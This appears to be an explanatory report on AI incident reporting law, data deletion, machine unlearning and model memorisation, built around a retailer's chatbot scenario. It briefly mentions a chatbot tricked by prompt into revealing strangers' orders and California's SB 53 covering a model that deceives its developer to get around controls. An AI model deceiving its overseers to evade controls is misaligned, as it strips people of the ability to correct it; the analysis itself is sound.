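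Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only once reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The duty to report therefore doesn't apply when a researcher demonstrates a malicious prompt on a test account, but it does when a thief uses that prompt on real customers, provided that fooling a model with a prompt counts as exploiting a flaw in the product. It probably does, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit.

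Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. If a manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the national response team can. Helping attackers is much less of a concern here than under ETSI's duty to disclose unresolved threats, because this duty starts only when somebody is already exploiting the flaw. However, a notice with too much detail can still help other attackers.

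### A voice assistant in the home

Home voice assistants are an example of what the rest of the Act will require. The Act lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among its "important" products, and ETSI has been drafting a standard for them. Manufacturers have a practical reason to want one, because they can assess an important product themselves if they apply a harmonised standard in full, and otherwise need an outside assessor.

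Suppose a company starts selling a speaker in January 2028 that sends spoken questions to a language model the company runs in its own data centre. The speaker can't answer without the model, so the Act covers both the speaker and the model. The company must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the speaker for less time. It has to print the month and year when support ends where buyers can see it before they pay. Security updates must be free, and each must stay available for at least 10 years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later.

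ETSI's AI standard has no minimum support period, so this requirement is a big improvement for buyers. It may still be hard to apply to a model. The company can patch the speaker's software for five years, but some weaknesses of language models, such as indirect prompt injection, may have no patch. The Act obliges the company to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, so when it can't patch one, it would have to restrict what the assistant can do. It could, for example, require the owner to confirm any purchase on a phone.

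The speaker must also let its owner permanently remove all data and settings, securely and easily, and the instructions must explain how. A button that wipes the device but leaves five years of voice recordings in the data centre would not properly meet this duty, since the remote processing is part of the product. If the company trained the shared model on those recordings, "all data and settings" probably does not cover whatever the weights retain of one household's conversations, and the owner would do better to rely on the GDPR.

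A speaker sold in 2025 has less protection. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market, so the company must report exploited vulnerabilities in the speaker. The support period and the rule on removing data won't apply unless the company substantially modifies the speaker after 11 December 2027. Adding a new model that lets a speaker built for timers and music spend its owner's money would probably count as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's intended purpose.

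### Notices and deletion under data protection law

The GDPR applies to the retailer's chatbot whether it is on a website, in an app or in a speaker. The retailer must tell customers what it uses their data for, who receives it, and how long it keeps it or how it decides that. It must also inform people whose details it got from somebody else, normally within a month. The gift recipient, whom ETSI's standard does not require the retailer to notify, therefore has a legal right to notice unless notifying such people would take disproportionate effort. That exception will be harder to use if the retailer already has a postal address.

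When a breach exposes personal data, the controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It can skip these individual notices if encryption has made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it, and it can make a public announcement instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. A processor must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, and the controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

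The EU may soon relax the first of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours (Taylor Wessing, *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal*, 2025). The proposal would also require controllers to notify the authority only when the risk is high, which is already the test for telling individuals (Mondaq, *Digital package on simplification*).

The change in threshold matters more than the extra day. Under the proposal, a retailer that wrongly judged a breach to be minor would tell neither the authority nor its customers, and nobody outside the company could check its judgement. On the other hand, authorities could spend more time on serious cases if they no longer received so many reports of misdirected e-mails and similar mishaps. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on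 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the 72-hour rule remains the law for now.

The GDPR is also the strongest source of deletion duties. Controllers may keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the retailer has to choose one and be able to defend it. When the retailer leaves its supplier, the retailer chooses whether the supplier must delete or return the personal data it handled as a processor, unless another law requires the supplier to keep the data. ETSI only recommends putting comparable terms in a cloud contract.

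Individuals can also ask for erasure. The retailer must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex and it extends the deadline. It must normally pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to. The retailer can refuse while it still has a valid reason to hold the data, such as needing a conversation to defend a legal claim. Deleting a conversation from a log is straightforward, but if the retailer has fine-tuned a model on it, the retailer has to work out whether the request extends to the weights.

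### When a model itself is personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words and holds no information about identifiable people. On this view, a company that merely keeps a model isn't processing personal data, but people could still exercise their rights over the prompts and answers.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data can't be presumed anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose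 or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both tests take into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board wants evidence for this, so authorities should look at how the developer chose and cleaned its training data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and model inversion. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective steps, an authority can find that the developer failed its duty of accountability. The Opinion doesn't define "insignificant" with a number, so one recovered address in a million attempts might satisfy one authority but not another.

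The retailer's fine-tuned model seems likely to contain personal data. It was trained on a small set of real conversations, some of which included addresses, and the retailer has probably never tested whether an attack could extract training data from it. If the model does contain personal data, the retailer can't keep it indefinitely after the shutdown, and a customer's erasure request may apply to the weights.

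The Opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. An authority can fine the developer, restrict use of the model, or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If lesser measures are not enough, the authority can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model, but the order must be proportionate. Before the retailer deploys a model that contains personal data, even if someone else trained it, it should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous when the retailer starts using it, the developer's earlier breach shouldn't make that use unlawful.

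This test is demanding for a shop that rents a model from a large company and can't see the training data. The Board accepts that the depth of the assessment depends on the risks, so the shop can presumably rely on the supplier's documentation and any published findings by regulators or courts. The Opinion doesn't bind companies in the way a statute does, but an authority that departs from it can face a binding decision from the Board.

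France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published more practical guidance in 2025. It generally expects developers to test whether attackers can identify people from the model. When individuals make requests about their data, it treats retraining the model as the natural remedy where feasible. If retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts other measures, such as filters that stop the model from producing the person's data. Such filters would not protect people if the model can be downloaded, because others could run it without them.

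The pending EU reform could have weakened these duties. The Commission proposed clarifying when data counts as personal for a particular organisation, which might have let a retailer treat model weights as ordinary files if it couldn't identify anyone from them. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance* reports that the Board warned that changing the definition could significantly weaken privacy protection. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states have since agreed to keep the existing definition. The Parliament still has to negotiate the final text.

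### The United States and the United Kingdom

American state laws have focused on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

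SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would report a serious theft within five days even if no one was hurt. SB 53 also covers cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports go to officials and are exempt from California's public records law, so users may never hear about them.

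New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred. Neither law would cover the retailer. State data breach laws might, but they generally require notice only for listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a bank account number, and a chat about a late parcel often contains none of these.

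In the UK, the AI Code of Practice remains voluntary, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, doesn't make it binding. The Bill extends existing rules for essential services to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It would require a first incident notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, but much of the Bill depends on further regulations. A large model supplier could come within its scope, while a shop with a chatbot almost certainly wouldn't. The shop's binding duties come mainly from the UK's version of the GDPR, which has the same 72-hour rule.

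The Code could still become law. Like the Code, the UK's 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices was voluntary and became an ETSI standard. In April 2024 the UK made three of that code's rules compulsory, including one that manufacturers must state how long they will supply security updates. Those three were among the simplest to check. If AI rules follow the same path, publishing a contact for vulnerability reports seems more likely to become compulsory than disposing of model weights securely.

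### The deadlines side by side

| Duty | Trigger | Who must act | Who is told | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: notify the authority | Breach of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | May 2018 |
| GDPR: notify individuals | Breach likely to cause high risk | Controller | People whose data it exposed | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
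| GDPR: notify the controller | Any breach of personal data | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
| GDPR: respond to an erasure request | Request from an individual | Controller | The individual, and normally recipients of the data | One month, or up to three if complex | May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence of malicious exploitation | Manufacturer | National response team, ENISA and affected users | Authorities: 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix. Users: no fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 |
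| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Severe effect on a product's security | Manufacturer | National response team, ENISA and affected users | Authorities: 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month. Users: no fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: serious incident, high-risk system | Serious harm or breach of fundamental rights law | Provider | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
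| AI Act: serious incident, most capable models | Serious incident involving the model | Model provider | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
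| RAISE Act | Safety incident | Large frontier developer | New York State | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

### A breach of chatbot conversations

On the morning of Monday 7 December 2026, a customer in Dublin sends the retailer a screenshot of the chatbot showing her a stranger's order. By 2 p.m., the retailer's staff have confirmed that somebody used the trick for revealing orders over the weekend to collect 3,000 conversations and the attached orders. These records contain names, addresses, payment disputes and, in a few cases, medical reasons for returning a product.

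The 72 hours start when the retailer is reasonably certain that a breach has exposed personal data. The screenshot alone may not be enough, but the confirmed finding is, so the retailer must notify the data protection authority by two o'clock on Thursday. It can send what it knows by then and add details later. Under the Commission's proposal, the deadline would be two o'clock on Friday.

The retailer should treat the risk as high, because a fraudster could use a real payment dispute to write a convincing e-mail to the customer. It therefore has to warn the people affected without undue delay, including gift recipients whose addresses were in the orders. It would be sensible to disconnect the order database first, which takes minutes, and to send the warnings the same day if possible.

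If the chatbot is only on the website, the retailer probably doesn't have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it is also in the retailer's app and the attacker used the same flaw there, the retailer must send an early warning by two o'clock on Tuesday and a full notification by two o'clock on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The retailer would then have to send two sets of reports about the same event to different authorities, using different forms. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for such reports, but it isn't running yet.

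The AI Act doesn't require a high-risk report, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The supplier may still have to report the leak to the AI Office, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and a leak to which its model contributed could arguably be a serious incident. But the chatbot could show strangers' orders only because the retailer's database didn't check who was asking, so the supplier would have good grounds for treating this as a fault in the retailer's system. The supplier also may not learn of the leak unless the retailer tells it. SB 53 wouldn't apply, since nobody died or was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer.

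The deadlines would shift if the thief had taken the conversations from the supplier's servers instead. The supplier, as processor, would have to tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer's 72 hours would normally start when that message arrived. A supplier that investigated for two weeks before telling anyone would delay the warning to customers by two weeks. The retailer can prevent this by putting a notification deadline, such as 24 hours, in the contract.

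On Wednesday, one of the customers replies, demanding that the retailer erase everything it has about her. The retailer has until 9 January 2027 to respond. It can keep the records it needs to investigate the theft or defend itself in court, but it must delete whatever it has no other reason to hold. If it used her conversations for fine-tuning, it will also need to find out whether the model can reproduce them.

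## What it means to delete data from storage and from a model

ETSI requires organisations to delete data and models securely but does not specify what counts as deletion. This is well established for a file on a disk. It is harder to define for a trained model, because training on a customer's conversation slightly changes a great many weights, so there is no single location to wipe.

### Three levels of wiping storage

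Ordinary deletion usually removes only a computer's record of where a file is, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Media sanitisation makes the data itself unrecoverable. The usual reference is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), published as NIST SP 800-88. The current revision replaced the 2014 one in September 2025. The public draft from that July defined three levels of sanitisation.

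| Level | Typical methods | Who might still recover the data | Can someone reuse the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting every location a user can reach; a factory reset | Somebody with specialist tools | Yes |
| Purge | The device's built-in erase commands; destroying the encryption key; demagnetising | Nobody, even with the best laboratory techniques | Usually, though demagnetising ruins modern hard disks |
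| Destroy | Melting, burning or disintegrating the device | Nobody, even with the best laboratory techniques | No |

Clearing works less well on solid-state drives than on older disks because solid-state drives have spare capacity and move data around to spread the wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but its user can see only 900 GB. If the retailer's test server had such a drive, an employee could overwrite everything visible and still miss 124 GB, about 12% of the total, which might include customers' conversations. Overwriting again wouldn't help. Some organisations used to overwrite hard disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

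Physical methods can fail too. Demagnetising a solid-state drive may break it without removing the data, since the drive doesn't store data magnetically. Shredding is suitable only for the least sensitive material, because storage is now so dense that some shredding may be ineffective. An owner of moderately sensitive data may reasonably choose to clear a drive and accept some risk. But the retailer's logs include medical reasons for returns, so purging would be the better choice.

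### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging. If a drive has encrypted everything on it, destroying the key makes the data unreadable in a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. This method also allows selective deletion. The supplier could encrypt each of the retailer's 15 model files under a separate key, then destroy 14 keys and keep the one for an archived model.

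Cryptographic erasure fails if some of the data was on the drive before anyone switched encryption on, because unencrypted remnants may survive. It also fails if another copy of the key exists, for example in a backup or with a third party that holds keys for emergencies. Encryption software is riskier here than a self-encrypting drive because it often stores keys where other software can read them. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining it with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every copy of the key. Even then, an employee who had decrypted a model and saved it elsewhere would still have a usable copy.

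The encrypted data stays on the drive, so the encryption has to resist attack for as long as the data is sensitive. SNIA's *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation from a storage industry association, warns that encrypting large amounts of data under one key makes the key easier to find by brute force. The 2025 edition of the encryption standard behind most self-encrypting drives therefore recommends a limit of one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a maximum of 256 tebibytes. Earlier editions had practically no limit, so an old drive may offer weaker protection than its owner assumes.

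### Checking and recording the deletion

Whoever wipes a drive should check both that the process finished and that it was the right process. Chandramouli and Hibbard call the first check verification and the second validation. If an employee overwrites the visible part of a solid-state drive without errors, the wipe passes verification but should fail validation, because the overwrite missed the hidden 124 GB. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to read back samples of a drive's contents after clearing or purging, unless the organisation's rules require it.

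ETSI's *Environmental Engineering (EE); Assessment of material efficiency of ICT network infrastructure goods* (EN 303 800-2, 2025) requires equipment manufacturers to give users a way to delete data from every storage device that may contain it, and a way to confirm that the deletion worked. The standard comes from ETSI's environmental committee because a server is easier to reuse if its owner can wipe it reliably. Depending on the deletion method, users confirm the result by physical inspection, by a check of every area of memory, or by a special procedure for cryptographic erasure. If none of these works, the manufacturer may offer another check that the user accepts. Otherwise, the user must be able to remove the storage device and destroy it.

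The record of each deletion must include the responsible person and organisation, the date, and any warnings or errors, with room to note how someone dealt with them. It doesn't have to include the drive's serial number or the method, both of which are on the certificate that Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend. Neither record has to list which datasets or models were on the drive. The retailer would need to add the serial numbers to its own inventory to show later that it had wiped the drive holding version 3 of its model.

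The standard also excludes much of the equipment a large supplier might use to store models, including servers with more than four processor sockets and high-end storage systems that can hold more than 400 devices.

### When the data is in the cloud

A retailer that rents storage can't shred the disks, and usually can't send erase commands to them either. Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that cryptographic erasure may be the only practical option for cloud storage, and according to BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, the final revision keeps this position. When one drive holds several customers' data, the provider can erase one customer's part by destroying that customer's key, but only if it gave each customer a separate key from the start.

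If the provider controls the key, the retailer has to take the provider's word that every copy is gone. If the retailer manages it, the retailer can destroy the key without asking anyone, but must be sure that the provider never kept a copy. The notice for the final revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* lists new advice on when such externally managed keys may be acceptable. This arrangement can't cover a fine-tuned model while it is answering customers, because the supplier's computers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

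Shutting down a rented server may also leave its backups in place, according to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that process personal data.

Standards for sanitising cloud storage lag behind those for physical disks. In January 2026, IEEE 2883.2, a guide to media sanitisation for cloud and virtual storage, was still in development. SNIA's presentation, whose panel included both Chandramouli and Hibbard, listed what constitutes "proof" of media sanitisation among the open questions. For now, a written confirmation from the supplier is probably the best evidence the retailer can get, though its reliability depends on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping.

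### Defining deletion from a model

If the retailer no longer needs a fine-tuned model, it can wipe the file like any other. It is harder to meet a customer's request to remove her conversations from a model that the retailer wants to keep. Changing a trained model to do this is called machine unlearning.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) began *Making AI Forget You* with a similar problem. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, had e-mailed one of them to say some participants had withdrawn. Researchers had trained thousands of models on those records, and nobody had defined what it would mean for such a model to stop depending on one person's data.

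Ginart and colleagues' definition compares the model after deletion with one trained from scratch without the person's data. Training typically starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. For this reason, the definition compares probability distributions rather than individual weights. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the dataset and *D*₋ᵢ the dataset without record *i*, a deletion procedure is exact if the model it produces has the same distribution as *A*(*D*₋ᵢ). In other words, every possible model must be exactly as likely to result from the deletion procedure as from retraining.

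Retraining from scratch always meets this definition, but it takes a lot of computation. Ginart and colleagues found much faster methods for *k*-means, a simple technique that sorts data into groups around central points. One of their methods rounds each central point to a grid. Removing one record from a large group barely moves the average, so the rounded point usually doesn't change and the software has nothing to recompute. Across six datasets, their methods handled deletions over 100 times faster on average than the standard approach, but language models have no structure that makes deletion as easy.

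The retailer may not need a shortcut, though. It fine-tuned a rented model on only a few thousand conversations, so it could probably afford to go back to the supplier's original model and repeat the fine-tuning without one customer's conversations. This counts as exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data, as long as the supplier never trained the original model on those conversations. Retraining is much harder for the supplier, whose model may have taken months and a large data centre to train.

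Exact deletion doesn't make a model private. Ginart and colleagues point out that a procedure that published its whole dataset could still support exact deletion by publishing it again without the deleted record, even though everyone else's data would remain exposed.

### How close is close enough

Approximate unlearning allows the altered model's distribution to differ slightly from a retrained model's. Ginart and colleagues mentioned this possibility. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) credits the version researchers now use to Guo and colleagues (2020), who borrowed it from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about the data behind it.

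Let *U* be the model after unlearning and *R* a model trained without the deleted data. For every set *S* of possible models, the definition requires

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same inequality with *U* and *R* swapped. The set *S* can represent any test, such as all the models that correctly complete a particular customer's postcode. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

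Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose 1% of models trained without the customer's data would predict her postcode correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most 1.1% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 4, the limit is about 55%, and with ε = 5 it is above 100%, so the guarantee sets no useful limit in this case.

Delta (δ) is an extra probability allowed on top of the ratio, and it matters most for events that should almost never happen. A model that has never seen a customer's 16-digit card number has practically no chance of producing it, and multiplying that chance by e^0.1 makes little difference. But δ = 0.001 would let one unlearned model in 1,000 produce the number. This probability applies to each run of the unlearning procedure rather than to each customer question, so a retailer whose run produced such a model could leak the number repeatedly.

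Methods with a mathematical proof of such a bound are called certified. Most of the proofs assume that a model's error is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, as it is for some basic statistical models. A neural network's error has a far more complicated shape, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with proofs that cover it.

### Retraining in shards

SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed, makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how much of the model each record can influence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, summarise the approach. With 20 shards, it works as follows:

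1. The Developer divides the training data into 20 equal parts, or shards, puts each record in exactly one of them, and notes which.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models share nothing that they learn.
3. When a question comes in, all 20 models answer, and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, the Developer removes the record from its shard, discards that shard's model and trains a replacement.

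The other 19 models were not trained on the record and can stay as they are, so one deletion requires retraining on about 5% of the data. SISA can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices and storing a checkpoint before adding each new slice. The Developer then restarts from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted record was added, and also has to delete the later checkpoints.

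The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 19/20, so 20 random deletions all miss it with probability (19/20)^20, or about 0.36. On average, they affect 64% of the shards, about 13 of the 20. With 100 deletions, the average share is over 99%. Processing requests in batches still helps, because handling 20 requests one at a time would mean retraining on 5% of the data 20 times, as much work as one full retraining.

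One person's deletion request may cover many records. If a customer has had 30 conversations with the chatbot and the Developer scattered them across shards at random, her request would affect about 79% of the shards. Keeping each customer's conversations in one shard limits the request to that shard.

SISA has two main drawbacks for a chatbot: each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make it less accurate, and all 20 models have to answer every question. It also has to be in place before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a large language model whose makers didn't train it this way and can't convert it afterwards. The retailer could still use shards for its fine-tuning, but this wouldn't remove anything the supplier's original model had learned.

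### Why the weights can't prove that unlearning happened

Suppose the retailer gives a regulator its model's weights and says the model no longer depends on a customer's conversation. Thudi and colleagues argue that the regulator could not determine whether this is true by inspecting the weights.

The argument depends on how training works. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. A company that wants to fake unlearning can therefore look for substitute batches that don't contain the conversation but would have changed the weights almost identically. It then replaces every batch that contained the conversation in its training log, without changing the model.

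An auditor who reran any step from the edited log would get the recorded result to within a small tolerance, which auditors need because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The same weights would then be consistent both with training that used the conversation and with training that never did.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew substitute batches at random and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about one part in a million on their measure of distance between weights. When they restricted the substitutes to a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below one in 10,000. They tested a sample of steps rather than forging a complete log, and they called their results initial.

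A forged log is weak evidence about what the finished model retains, because the auditor checks each step separately, starting from the recorded weights, so the small mismatches don't add up. This weakens the argument that if other data could have produced the same weights, the conversation left no distinctive trace and the customer has little to complain about. Thudi and colleagues do suggest that easy forgery may be a sign that a training run leaks little about individual records. But if the model outputs the customer's address, she has good reason to complain whatever the log contains.

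*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) disputes how far the forgery works. It requires substitute batches to reproduce a training step exactly, and derives conditions under which this is impossible. Every checkpoint the researchers sampled met those conditions, including some that would count as forgeable under Thudi and colleagues' looser test. An auditor who can repeat the arithmetic to the last digit therefore has a much stronger check, but this requires close control of the hardware and software, which is difficult for a model trained across thousands of chips.

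### Verified training records and tests of the procedure

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the most a company can prove is that it followed a particular procedure. They recommend doing this with verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to show that a calculation used the stated inputs. This would stop a company from lying about which batch it used at a training step. But they acknowledge that a company could find substitute batches first and then honestly run the calculation on them. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

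An auditor could discourage cheating by choosing new random starting weights after the deletion request arrives. The company could then no longer pass off the old model as the result of the new run. It could still retrain with the conversation included and forge the log, but this would cost more than complying. That should deter a company that only wants to save money, but not one that badly wants to keep the data's influence on the model.

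Another approach is to test the unlearning method itself. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide some of the data into batches, train a model on a random half of them, and then use the method to unlearn that half. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the method works, the guesses should be right about half the time. If they are right more often over repeated runs, their accuracy gives a lower bound on the true ε.

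In experiments on images and Shakespeare's text, certified methods produced very small limits. Uncertified methods, such as training a model to do badly on the deleted data, often had limits above 50 or 60, at which the inequality guarantees practically nothing. The test can show that a method is bad, but a good score doesn't prove that a method works, since a cleverer auditor might guess better. The test also needs many rounds of training and unlearning, so a regulator could use it to decide which methods to accept, but not to check the one model the retailer hands over.

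Customers could try to verify deletion by planting an unusual phrase in their conversations that triggers a particular response, then checking whether the trigger still works afterward. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can game such tests.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) tests whether an unlearned model's outputs are statistically independent of the information it was supposed to lose. This avoids a direct comparison with a retrained model, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The paper proves that if the outputs are independent and the model remains useful enough, a form of the retraining guarantee follows. Independence is more practical to check because an auditor can estimate it from data. However, the customer would still be relying on a statistical estimate, and the auditor has to specify in advance what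 information to look for.

### Removing data and preventing an output

Even perfect unlearning might not achieve what a customer wants. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing a model's outputs, and argue that researchers and policymakers often confuse the two.

A model can output information that was not in its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. If a user supplies that person's age and address, the model may combine these with general patterns and correctly infer something about her health. It could also generate her phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Removing her data makes such outputs less likely but can't rule them out.

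It can also be unclear which records to remove. If the customer sent a gift, her address may appear in the recipient's conversation as well as her own. Deleting only her conversations would then leave the address in the training data, but deleting every conversation that mentions her would also remove other people's records, which they may want the retailer to keep. Unlearning methods start from a list of records, so someone has to decide which ones to include before using them.

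Suppression has the opposite weakness, because it leaves any data the model memorised in the weights. The retailer could train its model to refuse questions about the customer, or add a filter that blocks her address. But a thief who copied the weights wouldn't copy the filter with them, and a different wording might get past it even on the retailer's own website. Suppression can also require the retailer to keep the data, since a filter that blocks an exact address needs that address, or something derived from it, to compare with each answer.

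One argument for filters is that people mostly care about whether their details get out. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the retailer's servers and has a well-tested filter, and France's data protection authority accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate. The argument is much weaker for a model that the retailer is about to sell with its garden-furniture business, because the buyer would receive the memorised address along with the weights and could switch the filter off.

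## Experiments on what models retain after deletion

Deleting a training set does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. How much this matters depends on how much of the text someone could extract from the model, and the most detailed measurements so far are of books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

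### How much text stays in the weights

The researchers gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could multiply 50 probabilities together instead of asking the same question thousands of times:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. Even at 90% per token, it is about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries on average. They repeated the test every 10 characters until the end of the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the final 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

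The table shows how coverage for two novels changes as the threshold gets stricter. The novels are the first *Harry Potter* book and *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
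| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* reaches about 96%. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the novel, it generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most models memorised very little of most of the other books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it memorised almost all of *1984*. A model with a low average rate of memorisation could therefore still have memorised a particular customer's conversation.

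Larger models generally memorise more text, and models are more likely to memorise famous passages, which recur in training data because they appear on many websites. Longer prompts can also recover more of a book. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But models of similar size can differ widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The researchers attribute such differences to training choices, such as whether a developer removes duplicates, though nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

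The retailer's conversations aren't widely copied online, so *Harry Potter* is a poor guide to how well a model would memorise them. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on a million web passages without duplicates and checked which passages the models could continue exactly for 50 tokens. A small Pythia model memorised 0.17% of the passages, one about nine times larger memorised 0.33%, and a large OLMo-2 model memorised 8.9%. If a model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the retailer's conversations memorised them at similar rates, it might memorise anywhere from about nine to 445 of them.

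The memorised passages tended to be simple and predictable, but the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models had none in common. The retailer therefore couldn't tell which of its conversations a particular model would retain just by reading them.

### Separating memorisation from a good guess

A model can complete a sentence correctly without having memorised it, especially if the sentence is routine. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text the model has not seen. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the last 10 tokens of about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was ordinary prediction.

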